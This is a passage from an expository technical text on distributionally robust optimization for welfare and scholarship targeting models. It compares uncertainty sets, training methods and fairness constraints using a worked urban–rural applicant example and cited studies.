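The running example has 1,000 applicants, 800 urban and 200 rural. The model misjudges 80 of the urban applicants and 60 of the rural ones. With α = 0.4, the adversary picks the 400 applicants on whom the model performs worst.

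- If region is all the adversary can select by, the worst choice is all 200 rural applicants and any 200 typical urban ones. The model misjudges 60 + 20 = 80 of these, or 20%.
- If the adversary can also see outcomes, the worst choice includes all 140 misjudged applicants and 260 others. The error is 140/400, or 35%.

The dual gives the same figures. The joint version uses each person's loss ℓ, and its minimum, at η = 0, is 0.14/0.4 = 0.35. The X-only version replaces ℓ with the expected loss r(X), which is 0.1 for urban and 0.3 for rural applicants. Its minimum, at η = 0.1, is 0.1 + 2.5 · 0.2 · (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.20. Averaging over outcomes before applying the threshold cannot raise the result, so the joint worst case is never below the X-only one. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong show that the two are equal if X completely determines Y.

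Suppose the adversary creates a pool with 35% errors by making the misjudged applicants 2.5 times as common and thinning out all the others evenly. The urban error then rises from 10% to 27% and the rural error from 30% to 59%, so this is not a covariate shift. A joint set therefore covers some conditional shifts, which may be what a programme wants. However, it also counts unavoidable errors as a weakness of the model. Some poor families look well off on every recorded trait, and any model will misjudge them. The joint adversary gathers exactly these people into one pool, although no outreach campaign or change of region is likely to produce such a pool.

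This can undermine the whole method when the loss is 0 or 1. The joint worst case is then the average error divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%, so it ranks models in the same order as their average error. Compare the running model with an invented rival that misjudges 15% of applicants in both regions:

| | Average error this year | Worst case, only region moves | Worst case, X and Y move |
|---|---|---|---|
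| 10% urban, 30% rural | 14% | 20% | 35% |
| 15% urban, 15% rural | 15% | 15% | 37.5% |

A planner who worries that more of the applicants will be rural should prefer the rival model, which the X-only criterion selects. The joint criterion selects the same model as ordinary training.

With other losses the two criteria can also favour different models, as Duchi and colleagues show with an invented regression. In 85% of cases X is positive and Y equals X plus large random noise; in the other 15% X is negative and Y equals −X exactly. The model must be a straight line through the origin. Ordinary training gives a slope of 1, with an average absolute error of about 0.8 for the majority and 1 for the minority. The joint adversary concentrates on majority cases with large random errors, which no slope could have avoided. The X-only adversary selects by expected loss, which is higher for the minority,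 so it pushes the slope towards 0, where the two groups have similar errors.

The 20% figure holds only if nothing but region can shift. If the adversary can also select by roof, schooling and family size, some rural applicants will have an expected error well above 30%, and the X-only worst case rises towards 35%. Duchi and colleagues point out that the analyst can choose which characteristics may shift by including only those in X and treating all the others as part of Y. A programme that expects new districts but the same sort of household within each district can let only district shift.

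### Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler balls

The limit 1/α applies to every density ratio separately. Another way to limit a shift is to put a ceiling on the average departure of the ratios from one. With w = Q/P as the density ratio, an f-divergence (which Kuhn and colleagues write as a φ-divergence) is

D(Q, P) = E_P[φ(w)]

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The uncertainty set is a ball that contains every Q with D(Q, P) at most the radius ρ. Two common choices are the chi-squared divergence, with φ(w) = (w − 1)², and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with φ(w) = w log w − w + 1.

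A move from 20% to 50% rural has density ratios of 0.625 and 2.5, so its chi-squared divergence is

0.8 · (0.625 − 1)² + 0.2 · (2.5 − 1)² = 0.1125 + 0.45 = 0.5625

If only the urban and rural shares can change, a ball of radius 0.5625 therefore allows a rural share of up to 50% and gives a worst case of 20%, the same as α = 0.4. Since E_P[w²] equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, the effective sample size after reweighting n records is roughly n/(1 + ρ) at the edge of the ball. For 1,000 records that is 1,000/1.5625 = 640, the figure found earlier for this shift. Some papers, including Duchi and Namkoong's, include a factor of ½ in the definition of the divergence, which makes the radius of the same ball 0.28125.

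As long as no density ratio would have to be negative, the chi-squared worst case has a closed form:

R(f) = average loss + √(ρ · variance of the loss)

For the X-only set the relevant variance is that of r(X), which is 0.0064. The formula gives 0.14 + 0.75 · 0.08 = 0.20. For the joint set it is the variance of the individual losses, 0.14 · 0.86 = 0.1204, and the worst case is about 40%. The general dual, which holds even when some ratios reach zero, is

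R(f) = min over η of { η + √(1 + ρ) · √(E_P[((ℓ − η)₊)²]) }

It has the same structure as the conditional value at risk, but squaring gives the largest losses more weight. Duchi and Namkoong derive it as one case of a formula for a family of divergences.

For the Kullback–Leibler ball the dual is

R(f) = min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ · log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

and the worst pool weights each person in proportion to exp(ℓ/λ). The shift to 50% rural has a divergence of 0.223. At that radius, with only the shares moving, the best λ is 0.144, which gives urban applicants a factor of 2 and rural ones a factor of 8. Each rural record thus counts four times as much as an urban one, just as 2.5 is four times 0.625. Because of the exponential, the worst-case risk can be infinite when the loss has heavy tails, as squared errors in consumption may have. Misclassification rates don't have this problem.

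At these sizes all three sets agree about region, but they differ in how they treat small groups and individual outcomes:

| Set | Size | Worst error, only region moves | Worst error, X and Y move | Largest new share of a group that was 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst subpopulation | α = 0.4 | 20% | 35% | 2.5% |
| Chi-squared ball | ρ = 0.5625 | 20% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | ρ = 0.223 | 20% | 41% | 13% |

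If the concern is a sudden influx from one small community, α = 0.4 is too weak, although it is adequate for the rural share. The divergence balls allow a small group's share to multiply because a large ratio adds little to the average when few people have it.

None of the three sets contains a distribution Q that includes a kind of applicant absent from the source. Kuhn and colleagues show that the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences are infinite for any such Q, so no finite radius admits it. If last year's records contain no rural applicants, the worst case these methods compute won't include any either.

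A larger uncertainty set does not always change the model either. Duchi and Namkoong show that if a linear model is correct and its errors are symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error for every f-divergence. In that case DRO, like reweighting, cannot improve the model, though it can still estimate the worst-case error. With limited data, its coefficient estimates may be less precise than those of least squares.

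### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball limits a shift by how far people's data would have to move. The analyst chooses a cost c(z, z′) of turning a record z′ into a record z. The distance between P and Q is the lowest average cost of turning one population into the other, called the optimal transport cost, and the ball contains every Q within a distance ρ of P. Strictly, this is a Wasserstein distance only when the cost is a power of an ordinary distance.

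The dual puts a price λ on movement:

R(f) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P[ sup over z of (ℓ(z) − λ · c(z, Z)) ] }

Suppose the adversary may alter recorded traits but not true consumption, and the cost is the resulting change in predicted log consumption. Of the 860 applicants whom the model classifies correctly, 50 have scores 0.1 from the cut-off, 100 have scores 0.2 from it, and the rest are further away. With ρ = 0.01, the adversary has a total budget of 10 for 1,000 people. Moving the nearest 50 across the cut-off uses 5, and the remaining 5 is enough to move 25 of the next 100. The model now misclassifies 140 + 75 = 215 people, or 21.5%. The dual gives the same result at λ = 5: 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.05 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.215.

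This suits the case where applicants learn which traits count. In the World Bank's sample formula, hiding an electric or solar light would lower predicted log consumption by 0.1178, enough to move any of those 50 applicants below the line if they start just above it. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong group such sets with X-only methods, because an infinite cost for changing Y means that only the characteristics can change. But a family that hides its light has the same consumption as before with different recorded traits. This alters the relation between Y and X, so the result is generally not a covariate shift.

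A Wasserstein ball can contain kinds of applicant that never occurred in the source, which the divergence balls cannot. Missing overlap remains a problem, however, because the source has no outcomes for these applicants. If the source is entirely urban, the ball represents rural families as urban families with slightly different records, so the worst case is reliable only if rural families resemble them. This assumption is built into the cost function, and whoever chooses that function has to decide how many years of schooling count as the same distance as a difference in roofing material.

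For a source with finitely many records, *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization via the Primal-Worst-Equals-Dual-Best Principle* (2021) gives conditions under which the worst-case problem becomes a finite convex program. One version of the program yields the worst-case distribution, which a planner could inspect to see whether it resembles a realistic pool of applicants.

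### Bounding the conditional shift

An X-only set assumes that P(Y|X) does not change at all, and a joint set lets the adversary spend the whole allowance on changing it. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, propose a set between these extremes. The mix of characteristics may change freely, as long as there is overlap, while the probability of each outcome given X may change by a factor of at most Γ:

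1/Γ ≤ Q(y|x)/P(y|x) ≤ Γ for every x and y

They derive this from a model of biased sampling. Suppose the scholarship fund, which kept no record of its interviews, admitted 40% of applicants with a certain set of grades. With Γ = 1.5, the chance of admission among these applicants must lie between 40%/1.5 ≈ 27% and 40% · 1.5 = 60%, both for those who would graduate and for those who would not. If Γ = 1, selection depended only on recorded characteristics and chance, as the selective-labels correction assumed.

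For people with given characteristics, the worst distribution gives weight Γ to the largest 1/(Γ + 1) of losses and weight 1/Γ to the rest. With Γ = 1.5, the largest 40% of losses are multiplied by 1.5 and the other 60% by two thirds. In the running example, the urban error can therefore rise from 10% to 15% and the rural error from 30% to 45%. In next year's half-rural pool, the worst-case error is 30%, compared with 20% under a pure covariate shift. Γ would have to be at least 1.75 to allow for the conditional shift described at the start, in which old weights raised the urban error to 17.5%.

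To train a model against this set, the analyst replaces the loss L with

(1/Γ) · L + (1 − 1/Γ) · a(X) + (Γ − 1/Γ) · (L − a(X))₊

and fits the model f and the threshold function a together. The threshold plays the part of η but may differ from one kind of applicant to another. Sahoo and colleagues call the method Rockafellar–Uryasev regression, after the authors of the underlying result on conditional value at risk.

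If f can take any form, the same f is best for every new mix of applicants, because the adversary's problem separates into one problem for each x. If f is restricted to a family such as linear formulas, the best f can depend on the mix. The analyst then has to multiply the loss by the density ratio of X, which requires knowing the new mix.

An invented population shows how this set differs from a joint set with the same limit Γ on every density ratio. Three quarters of people have X = 1 and an outcome of either 10 or −10. The others have X = 0 and an outcome of either 4 or −4. In both groups the positive outcome has a probability of two thirds, so the best predictions for squared error are 3.33 and 1.33. With Γ = 1.5, that probability could be as low as one half, so the conditional method predicts 0 for both groups. The joint method predicts 1.0 for X = 1 and still 1.33 for X = 0. This reverses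 the order of the two groups and gives the smaller one no protection, because the worst-case distribution concentrates the allowed shift where errors are largest. In a programme that ranks people, such a reversal could change who gets a place.

Sahoo and colleagues also tested both versions on real data. They trained the models on a large online health survey with a low response rate, then predicted a mental health measure in a telephone survey with a much higher response rate. The conditional version gave a better trade-off between accuracy on the two surveys. This setting resembles a programme whose past applicants selected themselves, though a survey score is easier to observe than what would have happened to a rejected student.

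Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong instead limit hidden factors by assuming that knowing the hidden factor would change the expected loss of people with given characteristics by at most δ. When δ is zero, this is the X-only set, and as δ grows, their method approaches the joint one. If remittances from abroad could shift the error rate of any kind of household by at most 5 percentage points, the worst case in the running example would be at most 20% + 5% = 25%. A limit on errors may be easier to discuss with programme staff than a ratio of probabilities, but unlike Γ, it depends on the model.

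### What a finite-sample guarantee covers

By definition, the expected loss of any model f on the new pool is at most R(f) if that pool belongs to the uncertainty set. If next year's pool is 60% rural, however, its chi-squared divergence from the source is 1.0, which is outside the ball of radius 0.5625, and the error is 22%, above the 20% maximum for pools inside the ball. Even with the expected rural share, a pool's error can exceed a limit that accounts only for shifts in X if rural families' circumstances have changed.

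A finite-sample guarantee also accounts for estimation error. The analyst has n records instead of the true source distribution, so they calculate the worst case over a set of distributions centred on those records. Duchi and Namkoong bound the resulting error for independent records and losses with a fixed maximum. For a chi-squared ball, the gap between the estimated and true worst-case risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With high probability, the model that minimises the estimated worst-case risk also has a true worst-case risk within a similar margin of the lowest achievable.

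The constants in the bound are too large for direct use. For one fixed model, a radius of 0.5625 and 90% probability, the bound on the gap is about 4 with 10,000 records, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. It falls to 5 percentage points only at around 110 million records. The actual uncertainty is far smaller. With 1,000 records, the joint worst case of 40% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The theorem is more useful for showing how larger sets increase the number of records needed. For divergences that penalise large density ratios more gently than chi-squared does, the estimation error can shrink at a rate of n^(−1/3) or slower, and Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can do substantially better in general. At n^(−1/3), halving the estimation error takes eight times as many records, compared with four times as many at n^(−1/2).

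X-only sets are harder to estimate when X contains many characteristics, because r(x) is an average over people with identical characteristics and most applicants are unique. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong assume that similar applicants have similar expected losses, and pool information across them. The error term in their guarantee shrinks at best as n^(−1/(d+1)) for n records and d characteristics, so with 30 characteristics, halving it would take about two billion times as much data. The method did much better than this in their simulations. With up to 50 characteristics and more than about 1,000 records, it had lower losses on the worst 5% of the population than ordinary training or joint DRO. Allowing only the mix of regions to change avoids the difficulty, since every region has many applicants.

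Many published guarantees for DRO assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Kuhn and colleagues review these guarantees at length but leave out those for a changed target distribution. The guarantees they review use the uncertainty set to allow for sampling error, so the radius shrinks as records accumulate. For example, a chi-squared radius of 3.84/n reproduces the usual 95% confidence interval for an average. If the rural share is 20%, this radius allows it to rise to 22.5% with 1,000 records, but only to 20.2% with 100,000. A programme that used this radius would be protected against sampling error but would have almost no protection against a change in the applicant pool.

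## Training a model for the worst case

The dual formulas let an analyst train a robust model by gradient descent, the usual method for ordinary models. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the model's weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The stochastic version estimates that direction from a small random batch of records at each step.

### Gradient descent on the dual

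To protect the worst-off fraction α, the analyst minimises η plus 1/α times the average of (ℓ − η)₊. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch and calculate each record's loss under the current model.
2. Give a weight of 1/α to every record whose loss is above η, and 0 to the rest.
3. Change the model slightly to lower the weighted loss.
4. Raise η slightly if more than a fraction α of the batch has losses above it, and lower it if fewer do.

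The threshold η settles near the level that a fraction α of losses exceed. If the loss is convex, as squared error is for a linear formula, Duchi and colleagues point out that the problem is convex in the model and η together. The procedure then cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

For a chi-squared ball, a record's weight is proportional to (ℓ − η)₊, so it grows with the loss. In an invented batch of five households, the final weights would be as follows:

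| Squared error | Ordinary training | Worst 40% | Chi-squared, ρ = 0.5625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.68 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Both methods have difficulties with small batches. With α = 0.05 and a batch of 100, only about five records influence each step, so the steps are noisy. The chi-squared dual contains the square root of a mean, A. When A is estimated from a small batch, its square root is too low on average, which biases the steps. The analyst can remove this bias by replacing √A with A/(2c) + c/2, whose minimum over c > 0 is √A, and updating c along with η.

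### Why classification error can defeat joint DRO

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, training for the worst case can return the same classifier as ordinary training. Hu, Niu, Sato and Sugiyama showed this in 2018 for joint sets based on f-divergences, and Duchi and colleagues cite the result as a reason to avoid joint sets.

As in the running example, the joint worst-case error for the worst-off fraction α is the average error divided by α, so minimising one minimises the other. The argument extends to other f-divergences because a 0/1 loss divides people into only two groups, the misjudged and the rest. Weighting people within either group differently would use up the allowed divergence without raising the error. The worst case therefore depends only on the average error, and rises with it. In the chi-squared ball of radius 0.5625, an average error of 14% becomes 40.0% and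 one of 15% becomes 41.8%. With a very large set, such as the one given by α = 0.1, both models have a worst-case error of 100%, so the criterion cannot rank them.

Analysts rarely train on the 0/1 loss, because a tiny change in the model usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. They use a smooth substitute such as log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. Joint DRO can then produce a different model, because the loss is larger for a confident mistake than for a narrow miss, but the highest losses may be noise. The alternatives are to restrict the adversary to named groups or to shifts in X.

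### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst named group. The standard algorithm, from the paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced the method for neural networks, keeps a weight q_g for each group and alternates between two updates:

- Multiply each q_g by exp(s · R_g), where R_g is the group's current loss and s is a step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
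- Take a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ q_g · R_g.

Suppose the weights start at the groups' shares, 0.8 urban and 0.2 rural, with s = 1, an urban loss of 0.1 and a rural loss of 0.3. After one update the rural weight is 0.23. If the losses did not change, it would pass one half after seven updates. In real training, the rural loss normally falls as the rural weight rises, and the weights stop moving when the two losses are equal.

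The group losses may never become equal. If the recorded traits predict rural consumption so poorly that the rural loss cannot fall below 0.25, nearly all the weight ends up on rural applicants, and an urban loss of 0.24 counts as no worse than one of 0.10. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss that a separate model achieves for that group. A very flexible model may instead fit every training record perfectly. Its loss is then zero in every group, so reweighting the groups has no effect, however badly the model does on new rural applicants. The subtitle of the Sagawa paper therefore stresses regularisation, meaning penalties that stop a model from fitting its training records too closely.

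Serving a group badly can also reduce its share of the applicant pool. Suppose that misjudged applicants never apply again and that nobody new arrives. If the model misjudges 10% of urban and 30% of rural applicants each year, the 800 urban and 200 rural applicants shrink to about 583 and 69 in three years. The rural share falls from 20% to 10.5%, and the average error falls from 14% to 12.1% because the group with the higher error rate now makes up less of the pool. A programme that retrains on each year's pool would then have even fewer rural records to learn from. With the rival model, which misjudges 15% of both groups, the rural share would stay at 20%.

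Hashimoto, Srivastava, Namkoong and Liang (2018) is an early study of this kind of loop, in which a model changes its own pool. *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection* (Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder, 2025) summarises the study as showing that minimising the worst-case risk across groups can prevent disparities between them when learning is repeated. How much this matters for an aid programme depends on whether people stay away after being wrongly refused.

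### Groups whose own distributions are uncertain

Group DRO treats each group's records as an accurate picture of that group. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, drop this assumption and put a Wasserstein ball around each group. Before each update of the group weights, their algorithm alters every training record to maximise its loss minus a penalty, weighted by γ, for the size of the alteration. It then calculates group losses from the altered records and continues as in group DRO. A very large γ would leave the records almost unchanged, and the method would reduce to group DRO.

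They tested the method on Adult, a set of 47,621 American census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their six groups combined three racial categories with the two outcomes, and the smallest had 501 people. They gave every level of education the same share of the training data but kept the natural mix in the test data.

| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
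|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% ± 2.7 | 56.1% ± 3.9 |
| Group DRO with uncertain groups | 71.5% ± 1.1 | 61.3% ± 6.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from using groups. Because the groups depend on the outcome and high earners are a minority, a model can have high average accuracy while misclassifying almost all the high earners in some group. The further gain from modelling uncertainty within groups is less certain, since the ranges for the worst group overlap. The gap was wider when Konti and colleagues varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. The worst group's accuracy was then 60% to 63% with the new method and 40% to 45% with group DRO. They reported each method at its best value of γ, a setting that group DRO does not have, but the new method's results changed little with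 γ. The best value in the main test was 0.0001, so low that the limited number of alteration steps probably restricted the changes more than the penalty did.

### Guarding against shifts in X alone

Because most applicants are unique, the X-only method of Duchi and colleagues pools information across similar ones, which it does by letting them share their losses. Let Bᵢⱼ ≥ 0 be the amount of loss moved from record i to record j, and let ℓ̃ᵢ be the loss of record i after all such moves. In the version that they use most, the analyst minimises

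η + (1/α) · { √(average of (ℓ̃ᵢ − η)₊²) + κ · average of Bᵢⱼ · distance(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) }

over the model, η and all the Bᵢⱼ. The constant κ is the price of moving loss. If one of ten nearly identical rural households has a loss of 1 and the others have 0, spreading the loss is cheap and leaves 0.1 on each, so an isolated mistake gets little extra weight. If the model misjudges all ten, their losses have nowhere nearby to go and the weight stays on them. At κ = 0 every loss spreads over the whole population, which gives ordinary training, and as κ grows the method approaches joint DRO. The price of this flexibility is computation, because 1,000 records require a million variables Bᵢⱼ.

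Analysts must choose α and κ without knowing the size of the group at risk. In a simulation where the true minority was 15% of the population, Duchi and colleagues trained a model with α = 0.3 and measured its loss on worst-off groups of many sizes. The loss stayed within 1.2 times that of the ideal model. The results varied with κ, but the method beat joint DRO for values of κ spanning several orders of magnitude.

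On real data, they first predicted how similar people judge pairs of words to be, using 1,989 individual ratings. Ordinary training did little better than chance on the hardest 5% or so of pairs. Joint DRO nearly halved the error there, and the X-only method reduced it further. They also trained models of wine quality on 1,500 red wines and tested them on white wines, a change that is probably not a pure covariate shift. The X-only method had lower losses than both alternatives, on white wines overall and on the worst-predicted subsets.

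The test closest to a selection programme used COMPAS, a data set on whether American defendants reoffend. Duchi and colleagues split the test data by each of seven yes-or-no attributes, such as being young or female, and recorded the error rate in whichever group was predicted worse. Ordinary training had error rates of about 38% for six attributes and 44.6% for youth. One version of joint DRO raised these rates by 4 to 11 percentage points and another by 1 to 7. The X-only method, at its better setting, lowered them by 1.1 to 2.6 points for six attributes and showed no clear difference for youth. These improvements are small for a method that is much harder to run, and they are smaller than the increases in error from joint DRO. The results also show that training with a smooth loss does not fix joint DRO's poor performance when the programme's concern is misclassification.

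### Outliers and wrong labels

Worst-case training focuses on high losses, and mistakes in the data produce some of the highest. Suppose an interviewer adds a zero to a household's consumption. A prediction that was exactly right now has an error of log 10, or 2.3, and a squared error of 5.3. If this happens to 10 of 1,000 households, and the other households' errors are normally distributed with a mean squared error of 0.2, the ten bad records account for about a fifth of the total loss in ordinary training, but more than half of the loss among the worst 5% of households. Much of the robust model's training would thus go towards fitting ten incorrect records.

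Wrong labels have a similar effect in classification. When a model gives the true outcome a probability of 99% but the record shows the opposite, the log loss is 4.6, compared with 0.01 for a correct record. The more accurate the model, the more reliably mislabelled people appear among its worst cases. If 2% of labels are wrong and α is 0.05, mislabelled people can receive 40% of the weight.

Even accurate data contain randomness that no model can predict. In the earlier regression with a noisy majority, Duchi and colleagues show that this noise makes joint DRO greatly overstate the worst-case loss. Their X-only method is less affected because it averages losses over similar people, which protects against scattered errors but not clustered ones. If one interviewer inflated consumption throughout a district, neighbours' records would all be wrong in the same way, and the district would look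 like a group the model serves badly. Konti and colleagues raise a related concern that group DRO can give too much weight to small, noisy groups.

Using absolute instead of squared error helps somewhat, since the extra zero adds 2.3 instead of 5.3. Staff can also recheck the households with the highest training weights before anyone relies on the model, which costs far less than checking the whole survey.

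### Choosing which questions to ask

A programme that expects to work in several regions can fit a separate model in each one but may want to use the same short questionnaire everywhere, which limits every model to the same questions. Swaroop and colleagues ask which k questions minimise the highest error across populations when each population has its own model, unlike group DRO, which trains one model for all populations.

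Trying every set of questions is impossible with more than a few dozen candidates. Their method instead adds random noise to each answer and adjusts the amount. Let S be the noisy answers. The lowest possible mean squared error in a population is

E[Y²] − E[(E[Y|S])²]

so a good questionnaire makes the second term large. The analyst fits one model per population on all the questions, estimates E[Y|S] by averaging its predictions over people with similar answers, and uses gradient descent to find noise levels that help the worst-served population. A penalty stops all the noise from falling to zero, and the k questions with the least noise win. The method drops the term E[Y²] because the questions do not affect it. That is harmless only if the term is equal in all populations. Otherwise, the method may protect the wrong one.

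In a simulation with three populations, the same five questions mattered in two of them but with opposite signs, so their effects nearly cancelled out in the pooled data. Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, chose five questions from the pooled data that gave errors of 1.01, 0.57 and 0.11 in the three populations, where an error of about 1 means no predictive value. The new method chose questions that gave errors of 0.23, 0.29 and 0.28. In American survey data from California, Florida and New York, the 7 questions it picked from 18 explained 97% to 99% of the variation in household income, compared with 69% to 77% for a robust version of Lasso. Figures that high are unusual for income and may mean that some of the candidate questions were almost direct measures of it.

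Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) got a very different result in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*. They tested the 2025 method, which Wilder had also helped to develop, on income data from the same survey but with a different set-up. The average reduction in error compared with a constant prediction was 0.092 for the 2025 method, 0.675 for pooled Lasso and 0.689 for their own new method.

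The new method, PopFS, discards unpromising questions with a quick screen, then swaps questions in and out and refits the best candidates in every population. It also replaces the strict worst case with a power mean of the populations' gains uᵢ:

(average of uᵢᵃ)^(1/a)

This is the plain average at a = 1 and the geometric mean at a = 0, and it approaches the smallest gain as a falls towards minus infinity. Suppose one questionnaire gives gains of 0.50 in the city and 0.20 in the countryside, and another gives 0.40 and 0.28. The first has the higher plain average (0.35 against 0.34), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.33 against 0.32).

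Lyu and colleagues tested sets of six questions on eight divisions of data into populations. PopFS had the highest average gain and the highest worst-population gain in all eight, though its lead was often small. Its average gain was typically 5%, and at most 22%, higher than that of the best older method. Lowering a from 0 to −1 raised the worst population's gain by about 11% and hardly changed the average. Robust and ordinary versions of the older methods performed nearly equally well on seven of the eight divisions, so on these data searching for good questions mattered more than robust weighting. All these methods protect only populations in the pilot data.

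*Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which questions to keep when nobody has yet sampled the future applicant pool. It assumes that later users will fit a Lasso-type model to the old records, weighted by new density ratios. The method discards a question only if a calculated bound proves that its coefficient would be zero for every permitted set of ratios, so it never discards one that such a model would need. The guarantee covers only ratios between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, with δ below 1, which excludes the ratio of 2.5 for rural applicants in the running example. The remaining list may also be too long for a short interview, because the method does not limit the number of questions.

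### Fairness constraints in a new pool

Some programmes add a fairness constraint to training. A common one, equal opportunity, requires the model to select the same share of each group among people with the favourable outcome, such as students who would graduate. A model that meets this constraint exactly on one year's applicants can violate it on the next year's.

Suppose a scholarship model selects 80% of future graduates from strong schools and 40% of those from weak schools, for both men and women. Last year half of the future graduates of each sex came from each kind of school, so the model selected 60% of the men and 60% of the women. The fund then recruits at girls' schools in poor districts, and three quarters of the women who would graduate now come from weak schools. Although the model and each applicant's chance of graduating have not changed, the model now selects only 50% of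 these women and still selects 60% of the men.

Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, found the same problem in German credit data. They took two existing methods that equalise the selection rates of creditworthy men and women in the source, and applied them to increasingly different target samples. The gap between these rates generally widened as the shift grew. A fund cannot measure such a gap directly when it makes its decisions, because it does not yet know which applicants will graduate.

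With overlap and good density ratios, the analyst can weight the old records when calculating each group's selection rate and apply the constraint to the weighted rates. Rezaei and colleagues consider this too fragile when some ratios are very large. They set up a game in which the model chooses predictions for the new applicants and an adversary chooses the probabilities of their unknown outcomes. The adversary tries to make the predictions look as bad as possible, but its probabilities must match certain averages in the source data and the estimated share of favourable outcomes in each group of the target. The model minimises its log loss plus a penalty for the fairness gap, both calculated from the adversary's probabilities. The analyst adjusts the penalty until the estimated gap is zero.

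Training for the worst case makes predictions cautious where the old records are sparse. In the version without the fairness penalty, the model multiplies the log-odds of each prediction by the source density divided by the target density, the inverse of the usual weight. For rural applicants in the running example, that factor is 0.4. Log-odds of 2 (a probability of 88%) would become 0.8 (69%). A fund that ranks applicants by probability might then pass over a strong rural applicant only because the old records include few people like her.

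Rezaei and colleagues tested the full method on four data sets with between 452 and 6,167 people, at three degrees of shift. It had the smallest average fairness gap in 10 of the 12 settings, and in four of those its prediction error was also as low as the best alternative's. On the smallest data set, the smaller gap came with slightly more errors. The method was sometimes highly sensitive to errors in the estimated density ratios. The researchers created every shift by sampling, so the relation of Y to X stayed fixed. If the new recruits from poor districts also graduate at a different rate from earlier students with the same records, the method's estimated gap can be zero when the true gap is large.

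## Choosing the uncertainty set

Before using any of these training methods, an analyst must decide which applicant pools the model should guard against. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call the choice of how large a shift to allow a longstanding open problem. Underestimating the shift even modestly can mean that the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the planner in the running example protects every subpopulation that makes up at least half of the source, so α = 0.5. No kind of applicant can then become more than twice as common, so the rural share can rise from 20% to at most 40%, and the worst-case error is 0.6 · 10% + 0.4 · 30% = 18%. If next year's pool is half rural, it lies outside the set, and the error is 20%, which exceeds the 18% bound.

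### Radii that shrink as records accumulate

Many published formulas for the radius come from a concentration bound, a theorem that limits how far a random sample is likely to be from the population that produced it. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives the standard version for a Wasserstein ball. With N records of m numbers each, and a probability β that the ball misses the population, the radius for large N is

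(log(c₁/β) / (c₂ · N))^(1/max(m, 2))

where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how heavy the tails of the distribution are. If m is 1 or 2, four times as many records halve the radius. If m is 30, halving it takes about a billion times as many, so for a typical proxy means test the bound is of little practical use.

*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) presents a method with a more modest aim. It picks the smallest radius at which, with 95% probability, the ball contains at least one population whose best regression weights are the true weights.

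The simplest case is an average. The smallest change to a sample that shifts its average by a given amount is to move every record by that amount, so the 95% radius is 1.96 standard deviations divided by √N. If log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.7, the radius is 0.019 for a survey of 5,000 households and 0.010 for one of 20,000. A drought that cuts every family's consumption by 10% moves each record by 0.105, about five times the first radius and eleven times the second. The larger survey therefore gives a smaller uncertainty set, which falls further short of covering the drought.

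Like the chi-squared radius of 3.84/n, both formulas cover only sampling error, and *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) notes that work on radii that shrink as the sample grows assumes no shift. Cross-validation doesn't account for shift either. The analyst splits the records at random into a few parts, often five, and tests each radius on the part left out of training. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) questions whether five parts suit every sample size. The bigger problem for a programme is that random parts of one pool all have about the same mix of applicants, so the test favours the radius that works best when the mix stays the same.

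An analyst can instead set two budgets, one for sampling error and one for a real change in the population. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) analyses a set of this kind, in which the adversary may replace a fixed fraction of people with anyone. The second budget does not shrink with more data, but it is very permissive. The move from 20% to 50% rural replaces 30% of the pool. If the adversary can choose any replacements, the worst-case error is 14% + 30% = 44%, even without sampling error. For a loss with no upper limit, such as squared error in consumption, the worst case is infinite however small the fraction is.

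### Applicants unlike anyone in the records

Divergence balls exclude any distribution containing a kind of applicant missing from the source. With thirty recorded traits, almost every applicant has a combination of traits that the source lacks. The divergence between two real pools is therefore infinite unless the analyst first merges the traits into broad categories, and the result then depends on the choice of categories.

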